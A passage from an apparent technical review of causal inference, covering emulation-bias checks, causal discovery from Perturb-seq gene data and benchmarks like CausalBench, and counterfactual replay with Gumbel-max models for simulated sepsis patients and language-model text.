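The threshold is much lower for the kidney stone data. For large stones, treatment failed in 31% of keyhole cases and 27% of surgical ones, a ratio of 1.16. A hidden trait need only exceed 1.16 on both counts to be a possible explanation for the difference.

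Analysts can also look for signs of hidden confounding by estimating effects they already know. If a drug has no effect on pneumonia but the adjusted records suggest that it does, something is wrong. Wang and Schneeweiss ran 35 such checks, using both known effects and known non-effects, and 83% came out as expected. But the checks were not very good at identifying bad estimates. Most of the imitations that failed a check agreed well with their trials, while the imitations of SAVOR-TIMI and IMPACT passed theirs despite their bad estimates.

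A newer approach, called "benchmark, expand, calibrate" in slides from the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy, uses a completed trial to estimate the error directly. Analysts first imitate the trial and measure how far their estimate is from its result. They then apply the same data and methods to a question that no trial has answered, and check how the new estimate would change if it had a similar error.

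For example, one trial compared two drugs for preventing blood clots after hip replacement. The ratio was 0.25 in the trial and 0.17 in the insurance records, about two thirds as large. An analyst studying the same drugs after knee replacement could test how the result would change if the records were off by the same factor. An estimate of 0.20 would then become about 0.29. The full method also accounts for each study's precision and uses a range of possible errors.

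The slides say that the assumption of similar errors is untestable. It seems reasonable when moving from hip replacements to knee replacements. Another of their examples moves from people having joint replacements to people who have already had a clot, and also changes the comparison drug. The assumption is harder to accept there, because doctors' reasons for choosing one drug over the other may be quite different.

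## Gene regulation in cells: learning the causal graph from experiments

Biologists rarely know in advance which way the causal arrows between genes point, whereas doctors know that a kidney stone has its size before anyone treats it. Many genes raise or lower the activity of others, and researchers have worked out only some of these effects. But they can intervene on a scale no hospital could. In a Perturb-seq experiment, researchers use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to switch off or turn down one chosen gene in each cell. A sequencing machine then counts the RNA molecules that each gene in the cell has produced, which is a measure of how active the gene is. One experiment can cover hundreds of target genes and more than 100,000 cells.

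The analyst therefore has the variables and many interventions but lacks the graph. Inferring the graph from data is called causal discovery. With a correct graph, a drug developer could predict what else would change if a drug blocked a particular gene.

### What correlations reveal about arrows

Take three genes, A, B and C, each scaled to have variance 1. Suppose all effects are linear, all noise is normal, and every arrow has strength 0.6. In the chain A → B → C, the activities of A and C have a correlation of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Among cells with the same activity of B the correlation disappears, because A affects C only through B. Statisticians say that A and C are conditionally independent given B. The partial correlation measures what remains once B is fixed:

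(r_AC − r_AB · r_BC) / √((1 − r_AB²)(1 − r_BC²)).

For the chain this is (0.36 − 0.36) / 0.64 = 0. For a collider, where A and C both affect B, it is (0 − 0.36) / 0.64, or about −0.56.

| Graph | Correlation of A and C | The same with B held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Chain, A → B → C | 0.36 | 0 |
| Reversed chain, A ← B ← C | 0.36 | 0 |
| Fork, A ← B → C | 0.36 | 0 |
| Collider, A → B ← C | 0 | −0.56 |

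Data can distinguish the collider from the other three graphs, which are Markov equivalent because they produce identical data. In general, two acyclic graphs are Markov equivalent if they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes have no arrow between them. The 25 acyclic graphs on three variables fall into 11 equivalence classes.

Inferring a graph from a table like this requires several assumptions. One is the causal Markov condition, under which a variable is independent of everything it does not affect, given its direct causes. The condition holds in any loop-free SCM with independent noise terms.

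Faithfulness is the assumption that the data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies. It fails when effects cancel. Suppose A raises C directly by 0.4 but also raises B by 0.8, and B lowers C by 0.5. The indirect effect is 0.8 × −0.5 = −0.4, so A and C are uncorrelated even though A affects C by two routes. Exact cancellation is unlikely in most systems, but it is more plausible in cells, which have many mechanisms that keep quantities steady. Near-cancellation is also enough to mislead an analyst with limited data.

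Causal sufficiency means that no unmeasured variable affects two or more of the measured ones. *Causal Network Discovery from Interventional Count Data with Latent Linear DAGs* (2026) argues that this may not hold in Perturb-seq data because the hidden state of a cell can influence many genes at once. For example, a cell about to divide may increase the expression of hundreds of genes together, and a method that assumes sufficiency will tend to draw causal arrows among them.

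Even if all three assumptions hold, conditional independence identifies the graph only up to its equivalence class (Kori and Russo, 2026, *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*).

### What turning down a gene adds

Turning down B and comparing the cells with undisturbed ones distinguishes all four graphs in one experiment. Of A and C, only C changes in the chain, only A changes in the reversed chain, both change in the fork, and neither changes in the collider.

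Single-gene experiments are less good at separating direct effects from indirect ones. Turning down A in the chain changes both B and C, and the same would happen if A also had its own arrow to C. To tell these cases apart, researchers must either hold B fixed while changing A or go back to testing for conditional independence.

The intervention also differs from do(B = b), which replaces B's mechanism entirely. CRISPR often weakens a gene without silencing it, and the remaining activity may still respond to the gene's usual regulators. In the data that most recent studies use, the curators counted a perturbation as successful if it cut the target's activity by at least 30%, though they also discarded cells in which the target remained fairly active.

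### Searching for the graph

Four variables can form 543 acyclic graphs, and ten can form about 4 × 10¹⁸. A computer scoring a billion graphs a second would need about 130 years to try every graph on ten genes. *DAGs with No Fears* (2020) notes that learning the graph is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Practical methods therefore search without scoring most of the possible graphs.

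The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, works from conditional independence tests.

1. Join every pair of variables with a plain line.
2. Remove the line between any two variables that are independent, then between any two that are independent given one neighbour, then given two, and so on. Record which variables separated each pair.
3. Wherever A and C are both joined to B but not to each other, check whether B was among the variables that separated them. If it was not, B is a collider, so draw A → B ← C.
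4. Give a remaining line an arrowhead if the opposite direction would create a loop or a new collider.

On data from the chain, step 2 removes the line between A and C because B separates them. Step 3 finds no collider, so the output is A — B — C with no arrowheads. This is the correct answer because the data support nothing more definite. PC's weakness is that it runs many tests in sequence, and an early error can misdirect later steps.

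NOTEARS, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in *DAGs with NO TEARS* (2018), turns the search over graphs into a search over numbers. It uses a matrix W, in which the entry Wᵢⱼ is the strength of the arrow from gene i to gene j, with zero meaning no arrow. The algorithm adjusts W to minimise the squared error in predicting every gene from its supposed causes, plus a penalty that discourages unnecessary arrows. It does this subject to the constraint h(W) = 0, where

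h(W) = tr(exp(W ∘ W)) − d.

Here d is the number of genes, W ∘ W is W with every entry squared so that positive and negative effects can't cancel, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The exponential of a matrix M is I + M + M²/2 + M³/6 and so on. Each diagonal entry of Mᵏ is the total weight of all routes that start at one gene, follow k arrows and return to it. The identity matrix I adds d to the trace, which the formula subtracts, so h(W) is zero exactly when the graph has no loops.

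For two genes joined by arrows of strength a and b in opposite directions, h(W) = 2cosh(ab) − 2. This is about 0.04 when a = 0.5 and b = 0.4, and 0 if either arrow is removed.

Because h changes smoothly with W, the algorithm can follow the slope of h. It increases the penalty on loops until h is close to zero, then deletes the weakest arrows. However, it can settle on a graph that is better than similar graphs but not the best overall. The time to compute h also grows with the cube of the number of genes, so doubling the number of genes makes the computation take about eight times as long. *PACER* (Viñas Torné, Fàbregas Salazar and colleagues, 2026) avoids the constraint by learning an ordering of the genes and allowing arrows only from earlier genes to later ones, which rules out loops from the start.

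### How simulated data can leak the answer

For two normally distributed variables, X → Y and Y → X are Markov equivalent. NOTEARS still often finds the correct direction in simulations, which is suspicious.

Suppose X has variance 1 and Y = X + U_Y, where U_Y also has variance 1, so Y has variance 2. If the algorithm draws X → Y, it leaves a variance of 1 unexplained in each variable, for a total error of 2. If it draws Y → X, it leaves 2 unexplained in Y and 0.5 in X, for a total of 2.5, so it correctly chooses X → Y. If we record Y in units twice as large, its variance falls to 0.5. The errors become 1.25 for X → Y and 1 for Y → X, and the algorithm chooses the wrong direction. If we rescale both variables to variance 1, the errors tie at 1.5.

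Simulated datasets usually add new noise to each variable, so variance tends to grow from causes to effects. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald showed in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (2021) that this pattern was strong in standard benchmarks. A deliberately naive method, sortnregress, sorts the variables by variance and predicts each from those before it. On the raw data, it did about as well as NOTEARS and similar algorithms, which lost most of their advantage when the data were rescaled. Scale would be legitimate evidence of causal order if every noise term had the same variance, but there is little reason to expect that of genes.

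### CausalBench

These problems make real experiments a more useful test. *CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark built from Perturb-seq data on two human cell lines, K562 from a leukaemia patient and RPE1 from the lining of the retina. After quality control, the K562 data cover 622 perturbed genes and the RPE1 data 383, with about 163,000 cells in each set. Around 11,000 cells in each set had no gene turned down. The benchmark holds back a fifth of the cells for scoring.

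Nobody knows the true graph for either cell line, so the main scores come from the held-back cells. The mean Wasserstein distance takes each arrow A → B in a proposed graph, measures how far turning down A shifts the distribution of B's activity, and averages these shifts. A higher average indicates a better graph.

The false omission rate is a check for missing arrows. Among random gene pairs with no path from A to B in the proposed graph, it is the share in which turning down A still has a statistically significant effect on B. Lower is better, but even a perfect graph would score about 0.05, because the test flags 5% of unaffected pairs by chance.

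In the first results, methods that used the interventions did no better than methods that ignored them. GIES, which extends the older method GES to interventions, failed to beat GES on either cell line. Sortnregress came first on RPE1. These results are partly due to scale, because many of the causal methods could not handle all the genes at once. The researchers split the genes into small groups and joined the resulting graphs, so a gene's regulator was often in a different group, which violates causal sufficiency.

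A public competition then required entrants to use the interventions. *A large-scale benchmark for network inference from single-cell perturbation data* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2025) reports updated scores that look very different from the earlier ones.

| Method | Uses interventions | K562: distance | K562: omissions | RPE1: distance | RPE1: omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean Difference (top 1,000) | Yes | 0.590 | 0.169 | 0.712 | 0.129 |
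| Guanlab (top 1,000) | Yes | 0.472 | 0.171 | 0.613 | 0.120 |
| DCDI-G | Yes | 0.183 | 0.182 | 0.185 | 0.133 |
| GIES | Yes | 0.155 | 0.182 | 0.144 | 0.137 |
| GES | No | 0.160 | 0.185 | 0.148 | 0.136 |
| NOTEARS (linear) | No | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.164 | 0.136 |
| PC | No | 0.154 | 0.184 | 0.166 | 0.136 |
| Sortnregress | No | 0.161 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.108 |
| GRNBoost | No | 0.132 | 0.122 | 0.123 | 0.104 |

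So interventions help, but mainly in the new methods. GIES and DCDI-G, which fit explicit causal models, still do little better than methods that don't use information about which gene was turned down.

The winning method, Mean Difference, ranks pairs of genes by how much the average activity of one changes when the other is turned down, and keeps the highest-ranked pairs. The benchmark then scores each pair by how much the whole distribution of activity changes under the same perturbation, measured in new cells. Mean Difference is therefore more or less estimating its own score, so its win is little evidence that it can discover causal structure. In a chain A → B → C, it would add an arrow from A to C, even though A affects C only through B. *The CausalBench challenge* (Chevalley, Sackett-Sanders and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges that the scores don't separate direct from indirect effects.

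Mean Difference also did well against databases of known gene interactions, so its list is useful to a biologist looking for strong effects. But the list is not the graph of an SCM. Its omission rate on K562 is only slightly better than 0.185, which is roughly what several sparse graphs scored and what an empty graph would probably score too.

### Newer results

Methods have become much faster. On K562, a version of PACER matched DCDI-G's distance of 0.183 in under a minute, while DCDI-G took almost six hours. On RPE1, its distance of 0.213 was the best in the comparison. But Viñas Torné and colleagues did not include the competition winners, whose published distances are mostly two to three times as high. These distances are averages over graphs with different numbers of arrows, so they are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large.

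*Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference* (Sprengel and Velten, 2026) is the most informative recent test because it runs the same methods on simulated cells, where the graph is known, and on real ones. With ten simulated genes and no measurement noise, causal methods did very well. On a scale from 0 to 1 that favours precision, DCDI scored 0.90 and AVICI, a neural network pretrained on simulated systems, scored 0.92. Mean Difference scored 0.80, and GRNBoost2, which does not use information about interventions, scored 0.53.

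Under realistic conditions, with 40 genes and noise like that of real sequencing, the advantage disappeared and Mean Difference performed better. DCDI did not finish within 48 hours on more than 50 genes.

The real data came from melanoma cells with 221 usable perturbed genes. Sprengel and Velten measured the overlap between two methods' graphs as the number of arrows in both divided by the number in either. On all 221 genes, the highest overlap between any two methods was 4.8%. However readable these graphs are, at most one can be close to the truth. Disagreement on this scale shows that most of the arrows depend on the choice of algorithm, though agreement would not have proved the graphs right.

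Some researchers hope to fill gaps in the data with neural networks that predict the results of experiments nobody has run. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* reports that adding such predictions to real measurements lowered the false omission rate of the best CausalBench methods. Alwani and Wang, in *Virtual Cell Models Inflate Perturbation Effect Sizes*, got less encouraging results when they ran causal discovery on predictions from four such networks. Three did not significantly beat a simple regression trained only on undisturbed cells. The best, STATE, reached an F1 score of 0.462, where 1 would mean finding every real effect and no false ones. Predictions may usefully supplement experiments, but they are not yet a good replacement.

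### Feedback loops

Genes often regulate each other in circles, which PC, NOTEARS and PACER all rule out. Suppose A raises B and B lowers A, with both activities measured relative to normal:

dA/dt = −A − 0.5B + c_A

dB/dt = 0.8A − B + c_B

The terms c_A and c_B are zero in an undisturbed cell. Setting c_A = −1 turns down A, and the system settles at A = −0.71 and B = −0.57. Turning down B instead, with c_B = −1, gives A = +0.36 and B = −0.71. Each gene affects the other, so an acyclic graph has to leave out one of these effects.

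Unrolling the graph over time, as with the school's terms, would remove the loop. But sequencing destroys the cell, so Perturb-seq provides one snapshot of each cell and no record of how it changed.

*Latent causal diffusions for single-cell perturbation modeling* (Lorch, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by assuming that cells have reached a steady state by the time they are measured. Its model adds random fluctuations to equations like the pair above and replaces their linear terms with a neural network. It learns equations whose steady states match the snapshots, both with and without perturbations. A linear approximation then gives one number for each direct effect. If the true system is linear and the perturbations are varied enough, every direct effect can be identified from exact knowledge of how each perturbation first pushes the system and where the system settles.

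They trained the model on perturbations of single genes and some pairs of genes, then tested it on other pairs. It predicted the resulting cells better than most rival methods in roughly 80% of cases or more, although a simple additive method with a learned correction did about as well on one of the two datasets. This test is more relevant to world models than CausalBench because it requires predicting the result of an intervention missing from the training data. It still does not show that the individual arrows in the graph are right, since different graphs can make similar predictions for the pairs tested.

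It is unclear how much loops explain the poor results on real cells. Chevalley and colleagues suspect that loops matter, because the best CausalBench methods allow them. But those methods also differ from the others in other ways, such as handling all the genes at once. Sprengel and Velten tested Bicycle, a causal method designed for loops. It came second at predicting affected genes on random sets of 40 genes but was closer to chance on a hand-picked set.

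### Graphs from experts and language models

Analysts can also build existing knowledge into a graph, using databases of biological findings to forbid or require particular arrows. One common rule allows arrows only from transcription factors, proteins that switch genes on and off. Adding this rule to the fastest version of PACER improved its distance on K562 from 0.153 to 0.183 but slightly worsened its omission rate, from 0.184 to 0.190. The rule removes some real effects along with the false ones, because genes also influence each other in other ways.

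Expert graphs also contain errors. The best-known test case is a network of 11 signalling proteins, published in 2005, with an agreed diagram. PACER inferred an arrow from the protein RAF to ERK that the diagram lacks, and Viñas Torné and colleagues point to later studies that suggest feedback between the two. *Predicting Causal Relationships from Biological Data* describes causal predictions about immune cells that held up across two independent studies but often disagreed with the KEGG pathway database, and either the predictions or the database could be wrong. Databases also cover heavily studied genes more fully, and may describe a different type of cell from the one being studied.

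A language model can propose a graph from the names of the variables alone. In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023), Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs such as altitude and temperature and asked which one causes the other. It was right 97% of the time, 13 percentage points better than the best earlier method, which used measurements of the variables. They also found that the model had memorised much of the benchmark, so we can't infer from the 97% how it would do on pairs whose answer nobody has published.

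That result is old by the standards of language models, and newer models surely capture more biology, but the difficulty with the test remains. A model trained on the literature is likely to do well on well-studied genes, where a database would also suffice, and to reproduce the literature's gaps and mistakes elsewhere. It is sensible to use such a graph to decide which arrow to test next, because a wrong suggestion wastes only one experiment. Treating it as the graph of an SCM would require evidence that its arrows predict the results of perturbations that were not public when the model was trained.

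## Simulated sepsis patients: what would have happened under another treatment

A hospital may want to know whether a patient who died would have lived on a different treatment. That outcome never occurred, so no record or trial contains it. The hospital also can't run an experiment on the patient to find out, the way a biologist can test an arrow between two genes by turning one of them down in fresh cells.

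Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, proposed a way to estimate what would have happened to a patient under another treatment. Their example is sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors treat over many steps. An algorithm can learn a treatment policy (a rule for choosing the treatment in each situation) from past records, and the policy may appear, based on the same records, to do better than the doctors did. Testing it on patients would be dangerous. Oberst and Sontag instead use a causal model to estimate how each recorded patient would have fared under the new policy. They then pick out the patients whose predicted outcome is very different from the recorded one, so that doctors can check whether the prediction is believable.

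### Why experiments cannot settle counterfactuals

A replay needs more than accurate predictions of what each treatment does on average. The two models from Bareinboim and colleagues, in which a treatment either does nothing or saves half the patients and kills the other half, show why. Let U be a fair coin with values 0 and 1, let X be 1 for treated patients and 0 for the others, and let Y be 1 for patients who recover. The two mechanisms are then

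Y = U

Y = X XOR U

where XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1. Half the patients recover under either mechanism, treated or not, so no experiment can tell the two apart.

If a treated patient recovered, U must be 1 under the first mechanism and 0 under the second. Without treatment, the patient would therefore have recovered under the first mechanism but not the second. Giving one patient both options in turn would help tell the mechanisms apart only if nothing about the patient changed in between, which cannot be expected in sepsis. Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026) prove in *WhatIf* that robots comparing actions under shared noise face the same limit.

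Some counterfactuals do have a single answer, and *Neural Causal Models for Counterfactual Identification and Estimation* (Xia, Pan and Bareinboim, 2022) gives a procedure for finding out which. The procedure trains neural networks to match the causal graph and all the available data, once while maximizing the counterfactual answer and once while minimizing it. If the two answers agree, the counterfactual is identified. For the treated patient above, the answers would be 1 and 0, so that counterfactual is not identified.

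### Between 43% and 86%

The data usually rule out some answers to a counterfactual question. Suppose a trial finds that 30% of patients recover untreated and 60% recover with treatment. What fraction of the untreated patients who did not recover would have recovered with treatment?

If 30 of 100 patients would recover untreated and 60 would recover if treated, the treatment could rescue between 43% and 86% of the 70 who would not recover without it. The figure is 43% if the treatment harms nobody, because the 60 then include all of the 30, so it rescues 30 of the 70. It is 86% if all 60 come from the 70, but then the treatment also prevents the recovery of the 30 who would have got better without it. The trial results are compatible with any figure in this range.

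Epidemiologists often choose 43% by assuming monotonicity, which here means that a treatment that raises the recovery rate never stops anyone from recovering. That is a strong assumption, since some patients may be allergic to the drug.

Further measurements can provide evidence against monotonicity. Suppose a blood test splits the same patients into two equal groups. Treatment raises recovery from 10% to 90% in one group and lowers it from 50% to 30% in the other. The overall rates are still 30% and 60%, but the treatment must harm at least a fifth of the second group. Calculating group by group gives a range of 57% to 86%, which excludes the 43% implied by monotonicity.

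### The Gumbel-max mechanism

A sepsis patient has many possible next states, so an assumption that covers only two outcomes is not enough. Oberst and Sontag use an example with four outcomes to show a problem with the obvious way to add noise. This method lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, draws a random point U on the line and takes the outcome whose segment contains U.

| Outcome | Probability under the treatment given | Probability under the alternative |
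|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Suppose the patient ended up in outcome 2, so U was between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the alternative treatment, values of U in that range produce outcome 3. If we list the outcomes in the order 1, 2, 4, 3, they produce outcome 4. The order is arbitrary, and no data can be used to choose it. Outcome 3 is also a strange answer, because the alternative treatment makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves outcome 2 just as likely as before.

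Oberst and Sontag rule out such answers with a condition they call counterfactual stability. Write pᵢ for the probability of outcome i under the actual treatment and p′ᵢ for its probability under the alternative. If outcome i occurred, the counterfactual outcome can be j only if

p′ⱼ / pⱼ > p′ᵢ / pᵢ.

The ratio is 1 for outcome 2, about 0.83 for outcome 3 and 2.5 for outcome 4. The patient would therefore have had outcome 2 or 4.

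The Gumbel-max mechanism satisfies this condition. It gives each outcome its own noise term gⱼ from the Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a long right tail, and selects the outcome with the largest value of log pⱼ + gⱼ. This distribution ensures that outcome j is selected with probability pⱼ. Changing the treatment changes the probabilities but not the noise. Outcome j can then replace the original outcome only if its log probability rises relative to the original's, as the stability condition requires.

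We only observe which outcome won, so abduction gives a range of possible noise values. The simplest way to sample them is to draw complete sets of noise terms and discard every set in which a different outcome wins. A faster method works because the winning total has the same Gumbel distribution whichever outcome wins. The program draws that total first, draws the losing totals from Gumbel distributions cut off at that value, and subtracts log pⱼ from each total to recover the noise. It then puts in the new probabilities and finds the new winner. For the patient in the table, 77% of replays stay in outcome 2 and 23% move to outcome 4.

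With only two outcomes, Gumbel-max always gives the same answer as assuming monotonicity. A patient recovers if the noise for recovery exceeds the noise for non-recovery by more than log(p_non-recovery / p_recovery). In the trial above, this threshold is 0.85 without treatment and −0.41 with it. Anyone who exceeds the first threshold also exceeds the second, so treatment harms nobody, and Gumbel-max gives 43%.

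### Replaying the ward

The simulated ward tracks heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose, each at levels such as low, normal and high. At every step a doctor can give antibiotics, drugs that raise blood pressure, mechanical ventilation or any combination of these. Patients die if three vital signs are abnormal at once, and go home when all four are normal and treatment has stopped. One in five patients has diabetes, which makes glucose fluctuate more. A discharge scores +1, a death scores −1, and a patient who has neither died nor gone home after 20 steps scores 0.

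Oberst and Sontag generated 1,000 patients under a very good policy that took a random alternative action 5% of the time. They then hid glucose and diabetes, estimated the transition probabilities from the remaining records, and computed the best policy for that incomplete model. Because they had the simulator, they could also measure this policy's actual performance. The table gives averages over 100 repetitions.

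| Average score | Glucose and diabetes hidden | Everything visible |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| New policy, estimated by reweighting the records | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| New policy, estimated by the learned model | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| New policy, true score | −0.27 | −0.19 |

Both standard estimates favour the new policy, which in fact does much worse than the old one.

To replay a patient, the program infers the noise at each step from the recorded state, treatment and next state. It then runs the learned model with the new policy's treatments and the same noise. The replay matches the record exactly until the treatments first differ. Averaged over all patients, the replays reproduce the learned model's own estimate of the new policy, so they overestimate the policy's benefit as much as the model does. They add a breakdown of the predicted gain by patient.

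In about 10% of the records, the patient died but the replay usually ended in discharge. Oberst and Sontag examine one of these patients in detail. The new policy would have stopped treatment while glucose was dangerously low, and all five replays showed a quick recovery. In the learned model, patients whose other three vital signs are normal usually go home when treatment stops. A doctor with the full chart would see the low glucose and reject the prediction.

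This is a good way to find a missing variable if the chart contains it. But the right-hand column of the table shows that the policy was also bad when nothing was hidden. A thousand patients are too few to estimate a model with 1,440 states, and reading individual charts seems less likely to expose that problem. The study also illustrates the review with only one patient and does not measure how often doctors would spot the flaw.

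### Bounds for a whole course of treatment

The main objection to Gumbel-max is that its noise is chosen for convenience, not learned from data. Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that data alone cannot distinguish it from any other mechanism with the same transition probabilities, and they leave open how much the replays depend on this choice. Comparing average outcomes with real ones would not help either, because every mechanism with the right transition probabilities gives the same average over patients.

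Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, avoid the choice by calculating the lowest and highest counterfactual probability over all SCMs that fit. A direct search is out of the question. Each possible noise value corresponds to a complete list of where every combination of state and treatment would lead, and even the reduced sepsis ward, with 144 states and eight treatment combinations, has 144¹¹⁵² such lists. They prove that the bounds depend only on the probabilities for the observed state and treatment and for the imagined ones. If p is the probability of what happened and p′ is the probability of the imagined outcome, the bounds without further assumptions are

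lowest = max(0, (p′ − (1 − p)) / p)

highest = min(1, p′ / p).

With p = 0.7 and p′ = 0.6, these are the 43% and 86% from the trial.

Such bounds are often too wide to be useful. For the patient with four possible outcomes, they allow any probability from 0% to 100% for outcomes 2, 3 and 4. Lally and colleagues therefore assume counterfactual stability and add their own version of monotonicity, under which observing an outcome cannot make it less likely in the replay, and an outcome that could have occurred but did not cannot become more likely. Outcome 2 then has a probability between 50% and 100%, a range that includes the Gumbel-max answer of 77%, and outcome 4 has the rest.

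Gumbel-max can break the new rule. In one small example, it counterintuitively raises the probability of a state from 60% to 65% even though the patient could have reached that state and did not. The rule is also an intuition that no experiment can check. Anyone who rejects either assumption can drop it and accept wider bounds.

Lally and colleagues then look for the policy with the best worst-case result within the bounds. On a sepsis simulator with a different scoring scale, its worst-case score averaged 1,660, compared with −85 for a policy chosen with Gumbel-max. Their policy was bound to score higher because it maximises the quantity being tested, but the size of the gap shows how badly a policy can do if Gumbel-max is the wrong mechanism. The cautious policy can also do worse on average, as it did for one patient who had died, although neither policy reliably improved on what had happened.

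These bounds still treat the transition probabilities as known. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) replaces each probability with a confidence interval estimated from data. It uses a simple navigation task to show how much each source of uncertainty matters. The evaluated policy's true average score in that task was 333.

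| Data used | Average lower bound | Average upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 recorded paths | 183 | 398 |
| 100,000 recorded paths | 228 | 392 |
| 1,000,000 recorded paths | 241 | 389 |
| Exact probabilities | 249 | 387 |

More data narrow the range at first, but even with exact probabilities it stays 138 points wide, entirely because the causal mechanism is unknown.

The 2026 method also searches for the fewest changes of action that would have guaranteed a better expected result. In one navigation run that ended in a fire, changing one action would have avoided the fire in most replays, but reaching the goal in most replays took two changes. Gumbel-max often underestimated how many changes were needed, particularly in the navigation task and an aircraft simulation. A hospital reviewing a death with that error would blame one decision when correcting it might not have been enough.

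Both sets of bounds assume that the recorded state contains everything that influences the treatment and the next state. The original sepsis model leaves out glucose, so the true answer could lie outside the bounds.

### Mechanisms that can be inverted

For outcomes on a continuous scale, such as blood pressure, a different assumption can give an exact answer. *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models* (Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah, 2023) studies bijective mechanisms, in which each outcome comes from exactly one noise value once the direct causes are fixed. Abduction then gives a single noise value, as it did for the student in the school example.

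Two bijective models can fit the same data and still give different counterfactuals. *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs* (Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman, 2023) gives an example in which U is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In both models, a treated patient has Y = U. An untreated patient has Y = U − 1 in the first model and Y = −U in the second. Untreated outcomes are spread evenly between −1 and 0 in both, so the data look identical. But an untreated patient with Y = −0.3 would have had Y = 0.7 with treatment under the first model and Y = 0.3 under the second.

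Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues prove that the counterfactual is identified if the noise is a single number, is independent of the direct causes, and always moves the outcome in the same direction as it increases, whatever the treatment. Each patient then has the same rank with or without treatment. An untreated patient with an outcome of −0.3 ranks above 70% of untreated patients, so with treatment the same patient would rank above 70% of treated patients, with an outcome of 0.7.

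The improvising version of the school model breaks this rule because a taste for improvising raises scores after a little homework and lowers them after a lot. Accepting the rule means choosing 1.9 over 0.4 as the student's counterfactual score. That choice may well be reasonable, but only knowledge of students can justify it.

Two further results allow for confounding between the direct causes and the noise. One uses an instrument, a variable that is independent of the noise and affects the outcome only through the outcome's direct causes. The instrument must strongly influence those causes and take at least as many values as they do. The other result uses measured variables that meet the back-door criterion, and it also covers outcomes with several dimensions.

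Bijective mechanisms are of little use for binary outcomes such as survival or recovery, because the noise could then have only two values. A treatment could leave a 30% recovery rate unchanged or change it to 70%, but not to 60%. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman prove that when the noise has many dimensions, as it does for counterfactual images, fitting the data does not determine the counterfactuals without stronger assumptions about the form of the mechanism. They suggest estimating the worst-case error of a trained model's counterfactuals before relying on them.

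### Replaying a language model

*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) applies Gumbel-max to the way a language model generates text. At each step the model gives every possible next token (a word or part of one) a probability, and a sampler picks one at random. Suppose the sampler picked token A when A had a probability of 0.6 and B had 0.4, and a change to the input makes the probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. Replaying the pick with the same noise is certain to give A again, whereas a fresh sample would give B 30% of the time. Reusing the noise therefore separates the effect of the change from random variation between samples.

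The objection to Gumbel-max is weaker for language models because engineers can build the sampler that way and store its noise. Rerunning the program with the stored noise then shows what it would have produced after a change. The Gumbel-max assumption matters again when someone has to infer the noise from finished text. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) does this by recovering noise that could have produced a given sentence, then reusing it to regenerate the sentence with an altered model.

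*Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies this idea to student writing, with a language model standing in for the student. Adjusting the recovered noise controls how closely the new text resembles the original. This could help produce matched examples, but students do not choose words by adding Gumbel noise to log probabilities, so there is little reason to think the student would have written the new text.

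*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that token-level replays always raise the probability of the original token, even if a different word would now express the meaning better. It proposes computing counterfactuals over the meaning of the text instead.

When an agent acts on an environment, the environment's response adds noise that is not recorded. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) replays a language-model agent's whole episode under a different prompt, reusing the noise in the agent's actions, the environment's response and the agent's final report. Because the environment is a black-box simulator, a separate learned model has to estimate the environment's noise, and any error in the estimate carries into the replay.

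Language models may also be able to do abduction. In *Counterfactual reasoning*, Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025) trained Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on an artificial linear regression task. The networks learned to infer the noise in an observed case and copy it to an altered version of that case. The evidence that this extends to stories is preliminary.

### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

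Unidentified counterfactuals matter most when someone wants to know whether a treatment did harm. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes a hypothetical disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments have an 80% survival rate, but Treatment 2 kills some patients who would have lived without it.

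They define harm by comparing what happened with what would have happened under a default action, here no treatment. The harm to a patient is the expected value of

max(0, utility under the default − utility in fact),

where utility measures how good the outcome is for the patient. Benefit is the same with the two terms swapped. Counting survival as 1 and death as 0 gives:

| | Survival rate | Expected benefit | Expected harm |
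|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0.3 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Treatment 2 kills 20% of the 50% of patients who would have survived untreated, so its harm is 0.1. For both treatments, benefit minus harm is 0.3, which is the gain in survival over no treatment. An algorithm that maximises average survival therefore ranks them equally. Richens and colleagues propose subtracting an extra penalty of λ times the harm, where λ expresses how much worse it is to cause a loss than to miss an equal gain.

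They applied this to doses of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, using a model fitted to data from randomised trials. A dose slightly below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and the drug's effect by only 2%. The 90% figure depends on how the model links one patient's responses at different doses, and trials do not measure that link.

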